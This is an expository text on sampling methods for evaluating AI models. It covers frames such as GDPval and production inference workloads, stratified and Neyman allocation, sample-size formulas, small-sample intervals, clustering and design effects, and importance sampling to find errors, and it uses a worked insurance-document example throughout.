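A new product has no logs to sample. *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) describes a milder problem, which is that teams usually build the test set first, before they know the real distribution. It recommends comparing the test set's labels with those of the training data as more training data arrives. This comparison can reveal an unlucky draw but not a faulty sampling frame, because the two sets usually share the same frame.

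The usual substitutes for missing usage data are records from a similar product, the business case and expert estimates. *Systematic Operational Profile Development for Software Components*, by Shukla, Carrington and Strooper, combines actual usage data with assumptions about intended use, which is useful when only part of a system is new. Musa and Williams suggest giving equal probability to the rare operations, or to all operations, as a last resort.

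If the insurance company gave its three kinds of document equal shares, it would estimate 75% for model A and 79.7% for model B. Both figures are too low, but they are closer to the truth than the archive's figures and rank the models correctly. With different accuracies on each kind, the result could easily have been the opposite. Musa argues that even an inaccurate profile is far better than none. This is plausible for deciding where to look for faults, but he bases it on experience, not measurement. For estimating accuracy, a rough profile is useful mainly if the evaluator publishes it with the accuracy on each kind, so that others can recalculate the estimate with better shares or a range of them. The company should also record the documents it receives from the first day of use.

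### GDPval, a frame built from economic statistics

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, is one of the few benchmarks that explain where their mix of tasks came from. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, and together about 76%. Within each sector, they took up to five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. A language model classified every task listed for the occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

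The official O\*NET data had no task ratings for 32 occupations, including software developers, so the team weighted those occupations' tasks by how often they appeared in the lists. The team also assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, which placed private detectives in retail.

The frame determines which occupations are in the test, but not how much each should count. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, so each occupation makes up 2.3% of the full set. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year, and concierges earn $1.8 billion. Weighted by wages, the managers would count for about 16% of the score and the concierges for 0.06%. Since models do much better in some sectors than in others, the weighting could change the result. Patwardhan and colleagues published the wage figures, so anyone can apply these weights.

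Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the individual tasks from their own work, so the tasks are not a random sample. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to contribute. Experts rated the tasks in the public subset 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but they judged each task separately, and a set of typical tasks can still miss most of a job. The 220 public tasks cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count.

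GDPval's frame excludes manual work by design, as well as sectors below the 5% cutoff, such as construction and agriculture. Even within the chosen occupations, it excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, which make up much of what a nurse or a sales manager does. The tasks also come with complete instructions, which real requests often lack. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average. A GDPval score therefore measures performance on self-contained, well-specified digital tasks, and it probably overstates how well a model would do these jobs as a whole.

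*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 more tasks that add 36 occupations to those in GDPval, for a total of 80. The paper states that the new tasks are not a GDP-weighted sample either, and it bases its results on the original 220 tasks.

### A production workload against five substitutes

Evaluators can rarely compare a test workload with the traffic it represents. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, for a platform that runs the language model GLM-5.3 for AI agents. They wanted to predict the platform's speed and capacity, not the model's accuracy, but the sampling problem is the same.

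They took about 2.2 million requests from four days of use and compared their lengths with those in WEKA, a public record of agent traffic, and in four benchmarks they had run on the same model. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The distance in the table is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of length. An input distance of 0.135 means that, at some input length, the shares of requests no longer than that differ by 13.5 percentage points.

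| Workload | Distance, input length | Distance, output length |
|---|---|---|
| HWE-Bench (hardware design) | 0.135 | 0.044 |
| CyberGym (security) | 0.140 | 0.133 |
| HANDBOOK | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 0.161 | 0.081 |
| WEKA (public record) | 0.223 | 0.212 |

None of the five matched production. WEKA was furthest away on both measures even though it was by far the largest, with 94,298 requests against at most 16,400 for any of the benchmarks. A second four-day window gave nearly the same distributions, so the differences were not specific to one week. Gretz and colleagues conclude that teams should record several benchmarks close to their intended uses, but they report no test of whether a blend would match production.

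The comparison is coarse because, for confidentiality, the team used only counts of requests in 20 length ranges, with no data on content or on which requests belonged to the same session. Two workloads could have the same length distribution and still consist of entirely different tasks.

When the team replayed the recorded benchmarks, the platform's best number of simultaneous sessions was about half that expected from the public records, and each processor handled about 60% as much work. The team blamed this mainly on differences between the workloads.

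### Wrong shares and missing kinds

WEKA had too many long requests compared with agent traffic, about a third of them above 200,000 tokens. An evaluator can correct for this by giving long requests less weight.

WEKA also had no sessions that began with the same text. The platform's router tends to send a request to a copy of the model that has already processed the opening of its prompt. All the sessions in Terminal-Bench, one of the recorded benchmarks, opened with the same long instructions, so the router sent most of them to the first few copies and left the others almost idle. Because no WEKA sessions shared an opening, this fault never appeared when they were replayed, and changing the weights of the requests would not have exposed it.

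The insurance company has both problems. To correct the shares, it weights each kind of page by its future share divided by its share of the test set. A typed form counts 0.57 times, a photo 1.6 times and a handwritten page 4 times. The weighted average score is 80% for model A and 82.6% for model B. These figures are correct if the archive's pages of each kind are as hard as next year's. The estimate is noisier than before because a few handwritten pages now account for a fifth of the total weight.

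Weighting can't make the sample represent doctors' notes, because the archive contains none. If the company gives handwriting a weight of 4, it is assuming that the models are as accurate on doctors' notes as on claim forms. Without that assumption, the other 96% of documents contribute 78 points to model A's accuracy and the notes contribute between 0 and 4, so the total is between 78% and 82%. For model B, the range is 80% to 84%. The ranges overlap, but model A would be more accurate overall only if its accuracy on the notes were more than 50 points higher than model B's.

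Collecting a small sample would resolve this. If the branches supplied 100 randomly chosen notes, the standard error for model A on that kind of note would be about 5 points, which would add only 0.2 points of uncertainty to the total.

The company can calculate these ranges only because someone listed doctors' notes and estimated their share. It can't do this for a kind of document that nobody has listed, so one precaution is to keep an "other" stratum in the profile and count the incoming documents that fit no other stratum.

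Gretz and colleagues looked for gaps more systematically by recording which lines of the platform's software each test workload ran. Extending a WEKA replay from 20 minutes to an hour reached 33 new lines but missed 32 that the shorter run had reached. Across 24 runs of all types, no workload triggered the code that moves stored data from ordinary memory back to the graphics processors. The team then wrote an artificial workload with 200 groups of prompts, which together were too large for the processors' memory, and it ran that code for the first time. This showed that the code worked under load, but the team had chosen the size and timing of the requests to trigger it, so the run did not show how often real traffic would need it.

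## Random and stratified sampling, and how many examples to draw

Once evaluators know what the pool contains, they can choose which examples to label. Suppose the insurance company can pay for 1,000 labels. Its pool is the archive, which is 70% typed forms, 25% photos and 5% handwritten pages. Model A reads 89% of the archive correctly, and the calculations below are for that model unless stated otherwise.

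### Simple random sampling

To draw a simple random sample, the company numbers the N documents in the archive, has a computer pick n of the numbers at random, and labels those documents. Every document has the same inclusion probability, n/N. The company then estimates accuracy as the share of labelled documents that the model read correctly.

This estimate is unbiased for the pool. If the pool has four documents and the model reads three of them correctly, there are six ways to pick two documents. Three of these pairs include the misread document and score 50%, and the other three score 100%. The average is 75%, which is the accuracy on all four. The average also matches the pool's accuracy for a pool of any size, because each document appears in the same fraction of the possible samples.

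This argument holds whatever the documents are like and whatever kinds of mistake the model makes, because the only random step is the draw, which the evaluator controls. Kawano and colleagues therefore treat an evaluation set as a fixed population and sample from it at random. An interval for that population's average still describes it even if users and systems change later. Evaluators who grade live traffic often lack a random sample, because many conversations reach a human grader only after a complaint or an automatic flag.

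The guarantee covers the pool and not the future. Even with the whole archive labelled, the company would still be nine points off for next year's documents. The formula for the standard error has the same limit:

standard error = √( (1 − n/N) × a(1 − a)/n )

Here a is the accuracy on the pool. The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the company has labelled every document, because the accuracy on the archive is then known exactly. Accuracy on next year's documents is still uncertain, so an evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the pool should leave the correction out.

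That leaves √(a(1 − a)/n), which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language-model tests scored right or wrong. Miller assumes that the test questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. Few benchmark makers drew their questions that way, but the formula gives the same value whether they did or not. For model A and 1,000 labels, it gives 0.99 percentage points.

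### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample of 1,000 documents contains 50 handwritten pages on average, but the number in a given draw could easily be 40 or 60. Model A misreads half of them, so a draw with too many handwritten pages gives too low a score. The company knows how much of the archive is handwriting, so it can remove this piece of luck with a stratified sample:

1. Divide the pool into strata and work out each stratum's share of the pool, Wₖ.
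2. Decide how many labels, nₖ, each stratum will get.
3. Draw a simple random sample of that size within each stratum.
4. Label the sampled documents and calculate the accuracy in each stratum, âₖ.
5. Multiply each accuracy by the stratum's share of the pool and add up the results.

The estimate is therefore

â = Σ Wₖ × âₖ

It is the same as weighting each labelled document by the number of pool documents it represents, called its design weight. The estimate is unbiased for the pool as long as every stratum gets at least one label. The weights matter whenever documents in different strata have different chances of selection. An unweighted average over 333 documents of each kind would give 75%, as equal shares did earlier, instead of 89%.

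Each stratum contributes its own sampling error, scaled by its share:

variance of â = Σ Wₖ² × aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ

The formula and the figures below leave out the finite-population correction. There are three common rules for choosing the nₖ. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the pool. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels. Neyman allocation makes nₖ proportional to Wₖ × sₖ, where sₖ = √(aₖ(1 − aₖ)) is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the stratum. It puts more labels in strata that are larger or have more varied outcomes, and it gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed number of labels.

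For model A, the standard deviations are 0.22 for typed forms, 0.40 for photos and 0.50 for handwriting. Multiplying each by its group's share gives 0.153, 0.100 and 0.025, so Neyman allocation assigns the groups roughly 550, 360 and 90 of the 1,000 labels.

| | Typed / photo / handwritten labels | Standard error, archive | Standard error, handwriting alone | Standard error, future mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
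| Simple random | about 700 / 250 / 50 | 0.99 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Proportional | 700 / 250 / 50 | 0.93 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Neyman | 550 / 360 / 90 | 0.88 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Equal | 333 / 333 / 333 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The choice of sampling design hardly matters for the archive as a whole. The variance of model A's outcomes is 0.0979, of which 0.0858 lies within the three kinds of document and 0.0122 comes from differences in accuracy between them. Proportional allocation removes only the part between kinds, about 12%, so a thousand labels give the same precision as about 1,140 from simple random sampling. Under Neyman allocation, they give the same precision as about 1,270. Equal allocation is slightly worse than simple random sampling because it takes a third of the labels from a twentieth of the archive.

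If the company needs to know how often the model fails on handwriting, testing 333 handwritten pages looks much better than testing 50. With 50 pages, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to tell a model that fails on half the pages from one that fails on two-fifths. With 333 pages, it extends about 5 points either side.

The last column of the table is for an estimate of next year's accuracy, in which the company replaces the archive shares with the expected future shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. The ranking of the allocations reverses. Equal allocation is the worst of the four for the archive and the best for the future mix, since handwriting and photos will count for more next year. An evaluator should therefore allocate labels according to the mix that the final figure will use. (When the future mix is unknown, the allocation has to guard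 against several possible mixes, which a later section takes up.)

A company that has already labelled a simple random sample can still weight each stratum's result by its share of the pool. This is called post-stratification. With 1,000 labels and three large strata, it gives almost the same standard error as proportional allocation. Drawing by stratum is safer for small strata, because a simple random sample might include very few examples from them.

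### What Neyman allocation needs to know

Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the accuracy the evaluator is trying to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models because estimating the standard deviations would take a lot of labels. They use proportional allocation instead.

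A bad guess can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the company assumes that model A is right on 99.5% of typed forms, perhaps because the model's reported confidence is that high, but it is really right on 95%. The rule then gives typed forms only about 280 labels instead of 550, and the standard error rises to 1.02 points, higher than with simple random sampling. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) saw this happen on an image dataset, Pascal VOC 2007, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. The rule gave too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, even though its results on them still varied considerably.

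One remedy is a pilot sample. *ReLE* (2026), an evaluation system for Chinese language models, first scores 5% of each stratum to estimate how much the model's results vary there, then uses a Neyman rule to set the number of questions for each stratum. This lets the evaluator skip most questions in strata where the results hardly vary, but it's risky when the pilot is small. If the company used a pilot of 20 typed forms, model A would have a 36% chance of reading all of them correctly. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign no further labels to typed forms, which make up 70% of the archive. Assuming some minimum error rate in every stratum avoids this.

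The possible loss is often larger than the possible gain, which for model A is the difference between 0.93 and 0.88 points. Proportional allocation needs no guesses about accuracy, and with large strata it can't do worse than simple random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues recommend it as the default, and Neyman allocation only when the evaluator has well-calibrated predictions of the model's accuracy.

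### How much stratification gains in practice

The gain from proportional allocation depends on how well the strata separate examples the model will get right from those it will get wrong. Fogliato and colleagues proved that the best strata would group examples by the model's chance of answering correctly, if that chance were known for every example. In practice, they sorted examples into ten groups by the confidence of the model under test or of a larger model.

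In tests of CLIP, an image classifier, the benefit of stratifying varied across public datasets. On CIFAR-10, stratifying gave the same precision as simple random sampling with about a tenth of the labels. On Stanford Cars, it needed about a fifth of the labels. On Dmlab Frames, a set of scenes from a simulated environment, it didn't reduce the number of labels needed, because CLIP was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Grouping images by appearance generally helped less than grouping them by predicted correctness.

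Stratified sampling also produced a large gain in search evaluation. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect small changes in the relevance of search results. They divided queries by topic and popularity and used optimal allocation. At 2,000 queries, this reduced their measure of random variation by 48%, from 0.184 to 0.096. (Their table prints 52%, which is the fraction that remained.) Simple random sampling would have required about 7,300 queries for the same precision. The gain also depended on using the right estimator. At 5,000 stratified queries, the measure was 0.094 when they analysed the sample as simple random and 0.061 when they used the stratified estimator.

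Marsigli and Lopez de Haro gained much less from simpler strata on public data, although they saw a large gain on a private dataset.

| Test data | Basis of the strata | Random labels worth 100 stratified ones |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Fogliato and colleagues) | Predicted correctness | about 1,000 |
| Stanford Cars (Fogliato and colleagues) | Predicted correctness | about 500 |
| Pinterest searches (Wang and colleagues) | Topic and popularity | about 370 |
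| Private dataset (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro) | Predicted class and model version | about 250 |
| Credit defaults (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro) | One customer attribute | 111 |
| CIFAR-10 (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro) | Image brightness | 101 to 121 |
| Dmlab Frames (Fogliato and colleagues) | Predicted correctness | about 100 |
| MNIST digits (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro) | Predicted digit | 95 to 99 |

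CIFAR-10 appears twice, once with a gain of about ten times and once with almost no gain. The two teams tested different classifiers, so the comparison isn't exact, but the choice of strata probably explains most of the difference. Brightness is a poor predictor of whether a classifier will recognize a picture of a truck. The figures for MNIST, credit defaults and brightness all differ from 100 by no more than about the simulation's margin of error.

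Stratification faces a different obstacle on MNIST. The classifier was 99% accurate, so nearly every stratum had a very low error rate, and differences between strata contributed little variance for stratifying to remove. Suppose half the digits had an error rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%. Stratifying by those halves would remove only about 0.25% of the variance. When errors are rare, sampling likely errors more often helps much more, as the next section explains.

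Results for language-model benchmarks are mostly like those for MNIST. In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to cut down a benchmark: at random, by category, and by clusters of similar questions. They drew 100 subsets by each method and compared seven models' scores on each subset with their scores on the full benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, the average gap was 0.85 points under all three methods when they kept 1,500 of the 14,042 questions. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, the average gap ranged from 1.37 to 1.52 points.

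A question's subject is a weak predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. If accuracy averaged 68% across subjects, with a standard deviation of 13 points, the differences between subjects would make up only 8% of the variance, and stratifying would cut the standard error by 4%. An experiment of this size could easily miss that. This explains the result better than Das and colleagues' account, which is that random samples of this size vary so little that stratification has little left to reduce. Their account is true in absolute terms, but under proportional allocation the percentage reduction is about the same at any sample size.

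Eve and colleagues likewise found no detectable change in variance when they stratified data splits by class for three image models. They still recommend stratifying because it takes almost no extra effort and protects against an unlucky draw when a model does worse on some classes.

More elaborate ways of choosing a subset also have trouble beating random sampling. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. On the 44 text benchmarks, random subsets had an average error of 3.47 points, while the average errors of existing methods ranged from 3.23 to 20.98.

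Random subsets sometimes give very inaccurate scores. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset with too many hard ones lowers every model's score, and testing more models doesn't average the error out. Ling and colleagues therefore draw many random subsets, run a few inexpensive models on a larger set of items, and keep the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the larger set. This reduced the average error on text benchmarks to 2.92 points and made large errors rarer. The method works much like stratifying by difficulty, but items no longer have exactly equal chances of selection, so the simple proof of unbiasedness doesn't apply.

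All these studies measured error against the full benchmark, not against future data.

### How many examples to label

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 89% accuracy and 1,000 random labels, that is 1.9 points either way. Solving for n gives the number of labels needed for a margin of e:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a)/e²

A margin of one point takes about 3,800 labels, and half a point takes about 15,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels because the margin is squared in the formula. An evaluator who can't estimate the accuracy can use 50%, which gives the largest n. The company also needs to decide which figures must be precise. For handwriting alone, with an accuracy of 50%, a margin of five points takes 384 handwritten pages, nearly eight times as many as a proportional sample of 1,000 documents contains.

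Comparing two models can take more labels than measuring one, because the difference between them is often small. Miller recommends running both on the same examples and calculating the standard error from the difference on each example. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs, so this cancels much of the sampling error. On the archive, model A scores 89% and model B 87.25%. With 1,000 separate documents for each model, the standard error of the gap would be 1.45 points. With the same 1,000 documents for both and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it would be 1.02 points. The 1.75-point gap is still within the margin of error, and the company would need about 2,700 documents for an 80% chance of detecting it.

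In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used results from hundreds of models to measure how far apart two models had to be on a full benchmark for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. On MMLU, the models had to be 20 points apart with 10 random questions and 2 points apart with 500. Methods that choose informative questions did better on very small subsets, but random sampling did about as well at around 250 questions. Among 32 models of similar size, about half of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and no method could reliably rank such pairs from 25 questions.

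Many published rankings don't account for these limits. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for putting error bars on language-model tests, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators sometimes ask each question several times. This removes only part of the variation. In Miller's notation, if x is a model's chance of answering a question correctly and σ² the variance of its answers to that question, then with K answers to each of n questions

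variance = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives 100 independent results, not 1,000.

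### Small samples and failures nobody saw

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few examples or accuracy is very high. If model A reads 49 of 50 typed forms correctly, the usual interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which includes impossible values. If it reads all 50 correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%.

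*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the CLT-based confidence interval by simulation, drawing each model's true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer questions. The interval can be much less reliable for accurate models. A model with a 1% error rate will make no errors on 100 examples 37% of the time, and when that happens the interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy.

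They recommend either the Wilson interval, which replaces the estimated standard error with the one implied by each candidate accuracy, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. Common statistics packages calculate both. For 49 correct out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. With thousands of independent examples and an accuracy not too near 0 or 100%, the choice of interval makes little difference.

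When a test finds no failures at all, a shortcut known as the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With no failures in 1,000 random examples, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The limit of 0.57% for 520 harmful prompts in an earlier section came from the same equation. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

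The rule also gives the minimum size of a test. A team that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 examples with no failures. A small stratum with no errors is weak evidence for the same reason, since 20 correct readings in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

### Related examples

Both the rule of three and the usual standard error assume that examples are independent. But many test sets contain groups of related examples, such as several questions about one passage or many prompts written from one template. If a model misinterprets the template, it is likely to fail on most of those prompts.

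Survey statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect. Suppose each source supplies m examples, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when results from the same source are no more alike than other results and 1 when they are always identical. The variance of the average score is then larger than for independent examples by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

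If a test has 1,000 prompts, ten from each of 100 templates, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the prompts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. Writing more prompts from the same templates barely helps. With 100 prompts per template, the test would have 10,000 prompts, equivalent to 198 independent ones. Getting past 200 would require new templates, however many prompts were written from the existing ones.

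Some published benchmarks lose this much. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was 3.05 times as large, making the questions worth roughly 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so grouping questions doesn't always increase the error much.

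Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula by repeatedly drawing 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu varied the number of templates and recorded how much a small maths model's score fluctuated.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often the usual 95% interval contained the true score |
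|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, for which the formula gives a standard deviation 2.8 times as large for ten templates as for 100. The measured ratio on held-out questions was higher, at 3.5, because the benchmark has few templates. A test with 100 of them includes a large share of the total, so its score varies less than the formula predicts. After Qiu applied finite-population corrections, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52.

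Correlated examples reduce the effective sample size less when the correlation is weak. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the median correlation within projects was only 0.034. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. Choosing projects with equal probability also biased the average by 3 to 4 points, because small projects counted as much as large ones. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one project, nine of the 12 projects were never used because they had too few tasks.

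An evaluator with few sources can't reliably estimate ρ from the test itself. When Qiu resampled whole templates from tests with ten templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, and with a single software project they never contained it. Widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ taken from other data, raised this to between 93% and 98% for the tests with few sources. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten other systems were enough to estimate ρ. The correction was less reliable when a model had 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one success.

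A test with no failures is harder still, because identical results contain no information about ρ. The cautious choice is to count sources instead of prompts, in case prompts from the same source always pass or fail together. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts from 100 templates, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%.

The insurance company faces this problem if it pulls whole claim files. Fetching 250 claims with four documents each may be cheaper than fetching 1,000 documents from 1,000 claims, but errors cluster within a claim. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,000 clustered documents give about as much precision as 526 documents from separate claims. Pulling whole files therefore gives more precision per dollar only if it costs less than about 53% as much as fetching 1,000 documents from separate claims.

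Sampling by group can make the estimated score more or less reliable, depending on how the evaluator does it. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each test took all its problems from 12 of the groups, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of groups, the interval contained it 99% of the time, and the score varied about a third as much.

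## Sampling likely errors more often without biasing the estimate

When a model is usually right, most of the labels in a random sample go to examples it handled correctly. Evaluators can find more mistakes, and often estimate the error rate more precisely, if they sample examples the model probably got wrong more often and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose the insurance company has another model, which sends each document to a department. In a pool of 10,000 documents, the company marks 1,000 as suspicious because the model's confidence in them was low. The model misroutes 40% of these and 2% of the other 9,000, which makes 400 + 180 = 580 errors, or 5.8%. The company doesn't know these error rates, and it can label only 400 documents. A random sample of 400 would contain about 23 errors. If the company instead labels 200 suspicious documents and 200 others,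 it will find about 80 + 4 = 84 errors.

Errors now make up 21% of the labelled documents, more than three times the true rate. The company can correct for this because it knows each document's inclusion probability. A suspicious document had a probability of 1/5, so it represents 5 documents in the pool, and any other document had a probability of 1/45, so it represents 45. These numbers are the design weights. Adding up the weights of the errors gives 80 × 5 + 4 × 45 = 580 errors, or 5.8% of the pool, which is the true rate.

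### Why weighting removes the bias

With only two groups, this is the stratified estimate from the previous section. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a formula that also works when every example has its own inclusion probability πᵢ:

R̂ = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the labelled examples, and N is the size of the pool. Example i adds ℓᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds πᵢ × ℓᵢ/πᵢ = ℓᵢ. The whole sum therefore averages to the total loss in the pool, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the probabilities are, even if the company's suspicion score is useless.

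The evaluator has to know every inclusion probability, and none can be zero. If the company labelled only suspicious documents, it would miss the 180 errors elsewhere and report 4%.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, as happens here when the company pushes too far towards the suspicious documents.

| Suspicious / other labels | Errors found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 / 360 (random) | 23 | 1.17 |
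| 112 / 288 (Neyman allocation) | 51 | 0.87 |
| 200 / 200 | 84 | 0.96 |
| 300 / 100 | 122 | 1.29 |
| 390 / 10 | 156 | 4.0 |

If the company labels 200 documents in each group, it finds nearly four times as many errors as it would with a random sample and also gets a better estimate. If it labels only 10 documents outside the suspicious group, each of them represents 900 documents. About four times in five, none of the ten is an error and the estimate is near 4%. When one is an error, the estimate rises by 9 percentage points. The estimates would still average 5.8% over many samples, but the company draws only one sample, so its estimate will be either too low or much too high.

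A simple way to give each example its own probability of being labeled is Poisson sampling, which tosses a separate weighted coin for each one. The number of labels then varies by chance, and *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) shows that this can add a lot of noise to the estimate. In the insurance example, the variation barely affects an estimate that adds up the errors. But if the company used the same formula to add up the correctly routed documents, the standard error would be 6.2 points, because every extra document drawn would push the estimated accuracy up.

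Skalnes and Oberst recommend a procedure that keeps the desired probabilities but always draws the same number of examples. In simulations where the quantity being weighted had a mean far from zero, this cut the typical error by 26% to 30% compared with coin tosses. A team with a few strata gets the same protection by fixing the number of labels in each.

### Finding errors in neural networks

Software testers also oversample likely errors so that they can fix them. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, argued that when a network is accurate, most of the labels in a representative sample go to cases that teach the developer nothing. Their procedure, DeepEST, looks for clusters of examples with warning signs such as low confidence. It makes about 80% of its draws that way and the rest at random, so that it doesn't get stuck in one part of the pool.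 In their experiments, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger comparison by the same team, was less favourable to DeepEST. It tested eight procedures on 11 neural networks, nine image classifiers and two that predicted steering angles, drawing 200 examples at a time and repeating each experiment 30 times. The table gives the average number of errors among the 200 when the procedures other than simple random sampling used the classifier's confidence as the warning sign.

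| Procedure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| Stratified by confidence | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| Probability proportional to doubt (1 − confidence) | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| Two-stage (group first, then image) | 70 | 109 | 142 |
| DeepEST | 81 | 109 | 136 |

Six of the eight procedures, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well, so sampling in proportion to doubt found nearly five times as many errors on MNIST with little or no loss of precision. DeepEST found even more errors on MNIST, but its estimates were significantly worse than those of most other procedures.

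The two-stage procedure was the other exception. It first picks a group of images, with probability proportional to the group's total uncertainty, and then picks an image at random within the group. It rarely samples from groups on which the network is confident, so any error it finds there gets a very large weight and makes the estimated error rate jump. On one MNIST network, its median error was similar to the other procedures', but its root mean squared error was by far the worst because a few estimates were far off. More labels didn't reliably help, and for three combinations of network and warning sign, the procedure did better with 50 labels than with 800.

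The number of errors found also depended on which warning sign was used. When Guerriero and colleagues replaced confidence with a measure of how unusual the network's internal activity was, sampling in proportion to the warning sign found only 25 errors on MNIST instead of 70. Confidence also required less computation, because a classifier already outputs it.

These networks are small by today's standards, and their accuracies ranged from 57% to 95%, so errors were never very rare. Developers who retrain a network on the errors also need new test examples, because the retrained network has seen the old ones.

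### Monitoring a model that rarely fails

Oversampling likely errors improves precision most when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of a pool is wrong and all the errors lie in a tenth of it that the evaluator can identify. Stratifying by that tenth with proportional allocation would reduce the variance by only 9%. Taking nearly all the labels from that tenth would reduce it by about 90%, so each label would replace about ten random ones. If 20% of the pool is wrong and all the errors lie in an identifiable half, each label from that half would replace fewer than three random ones.

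Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured how much sampling likely errors more often improves estimates for models in production, where error rates are often very low. They used importance sampling, in which the chance of drawing an example rises with a score such as the classifier's uncertainty, and divided each drawn example's contribution to the estimate by that chance. They also tried importance sampling within strata, giving each stratum a share of the labels proportional to its size.

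| Data and error rate | Labels | Random labels worth 100 from importance sampling | Random labels worth 100 from stratified importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 1.0% | 100 | 784 | 897 |
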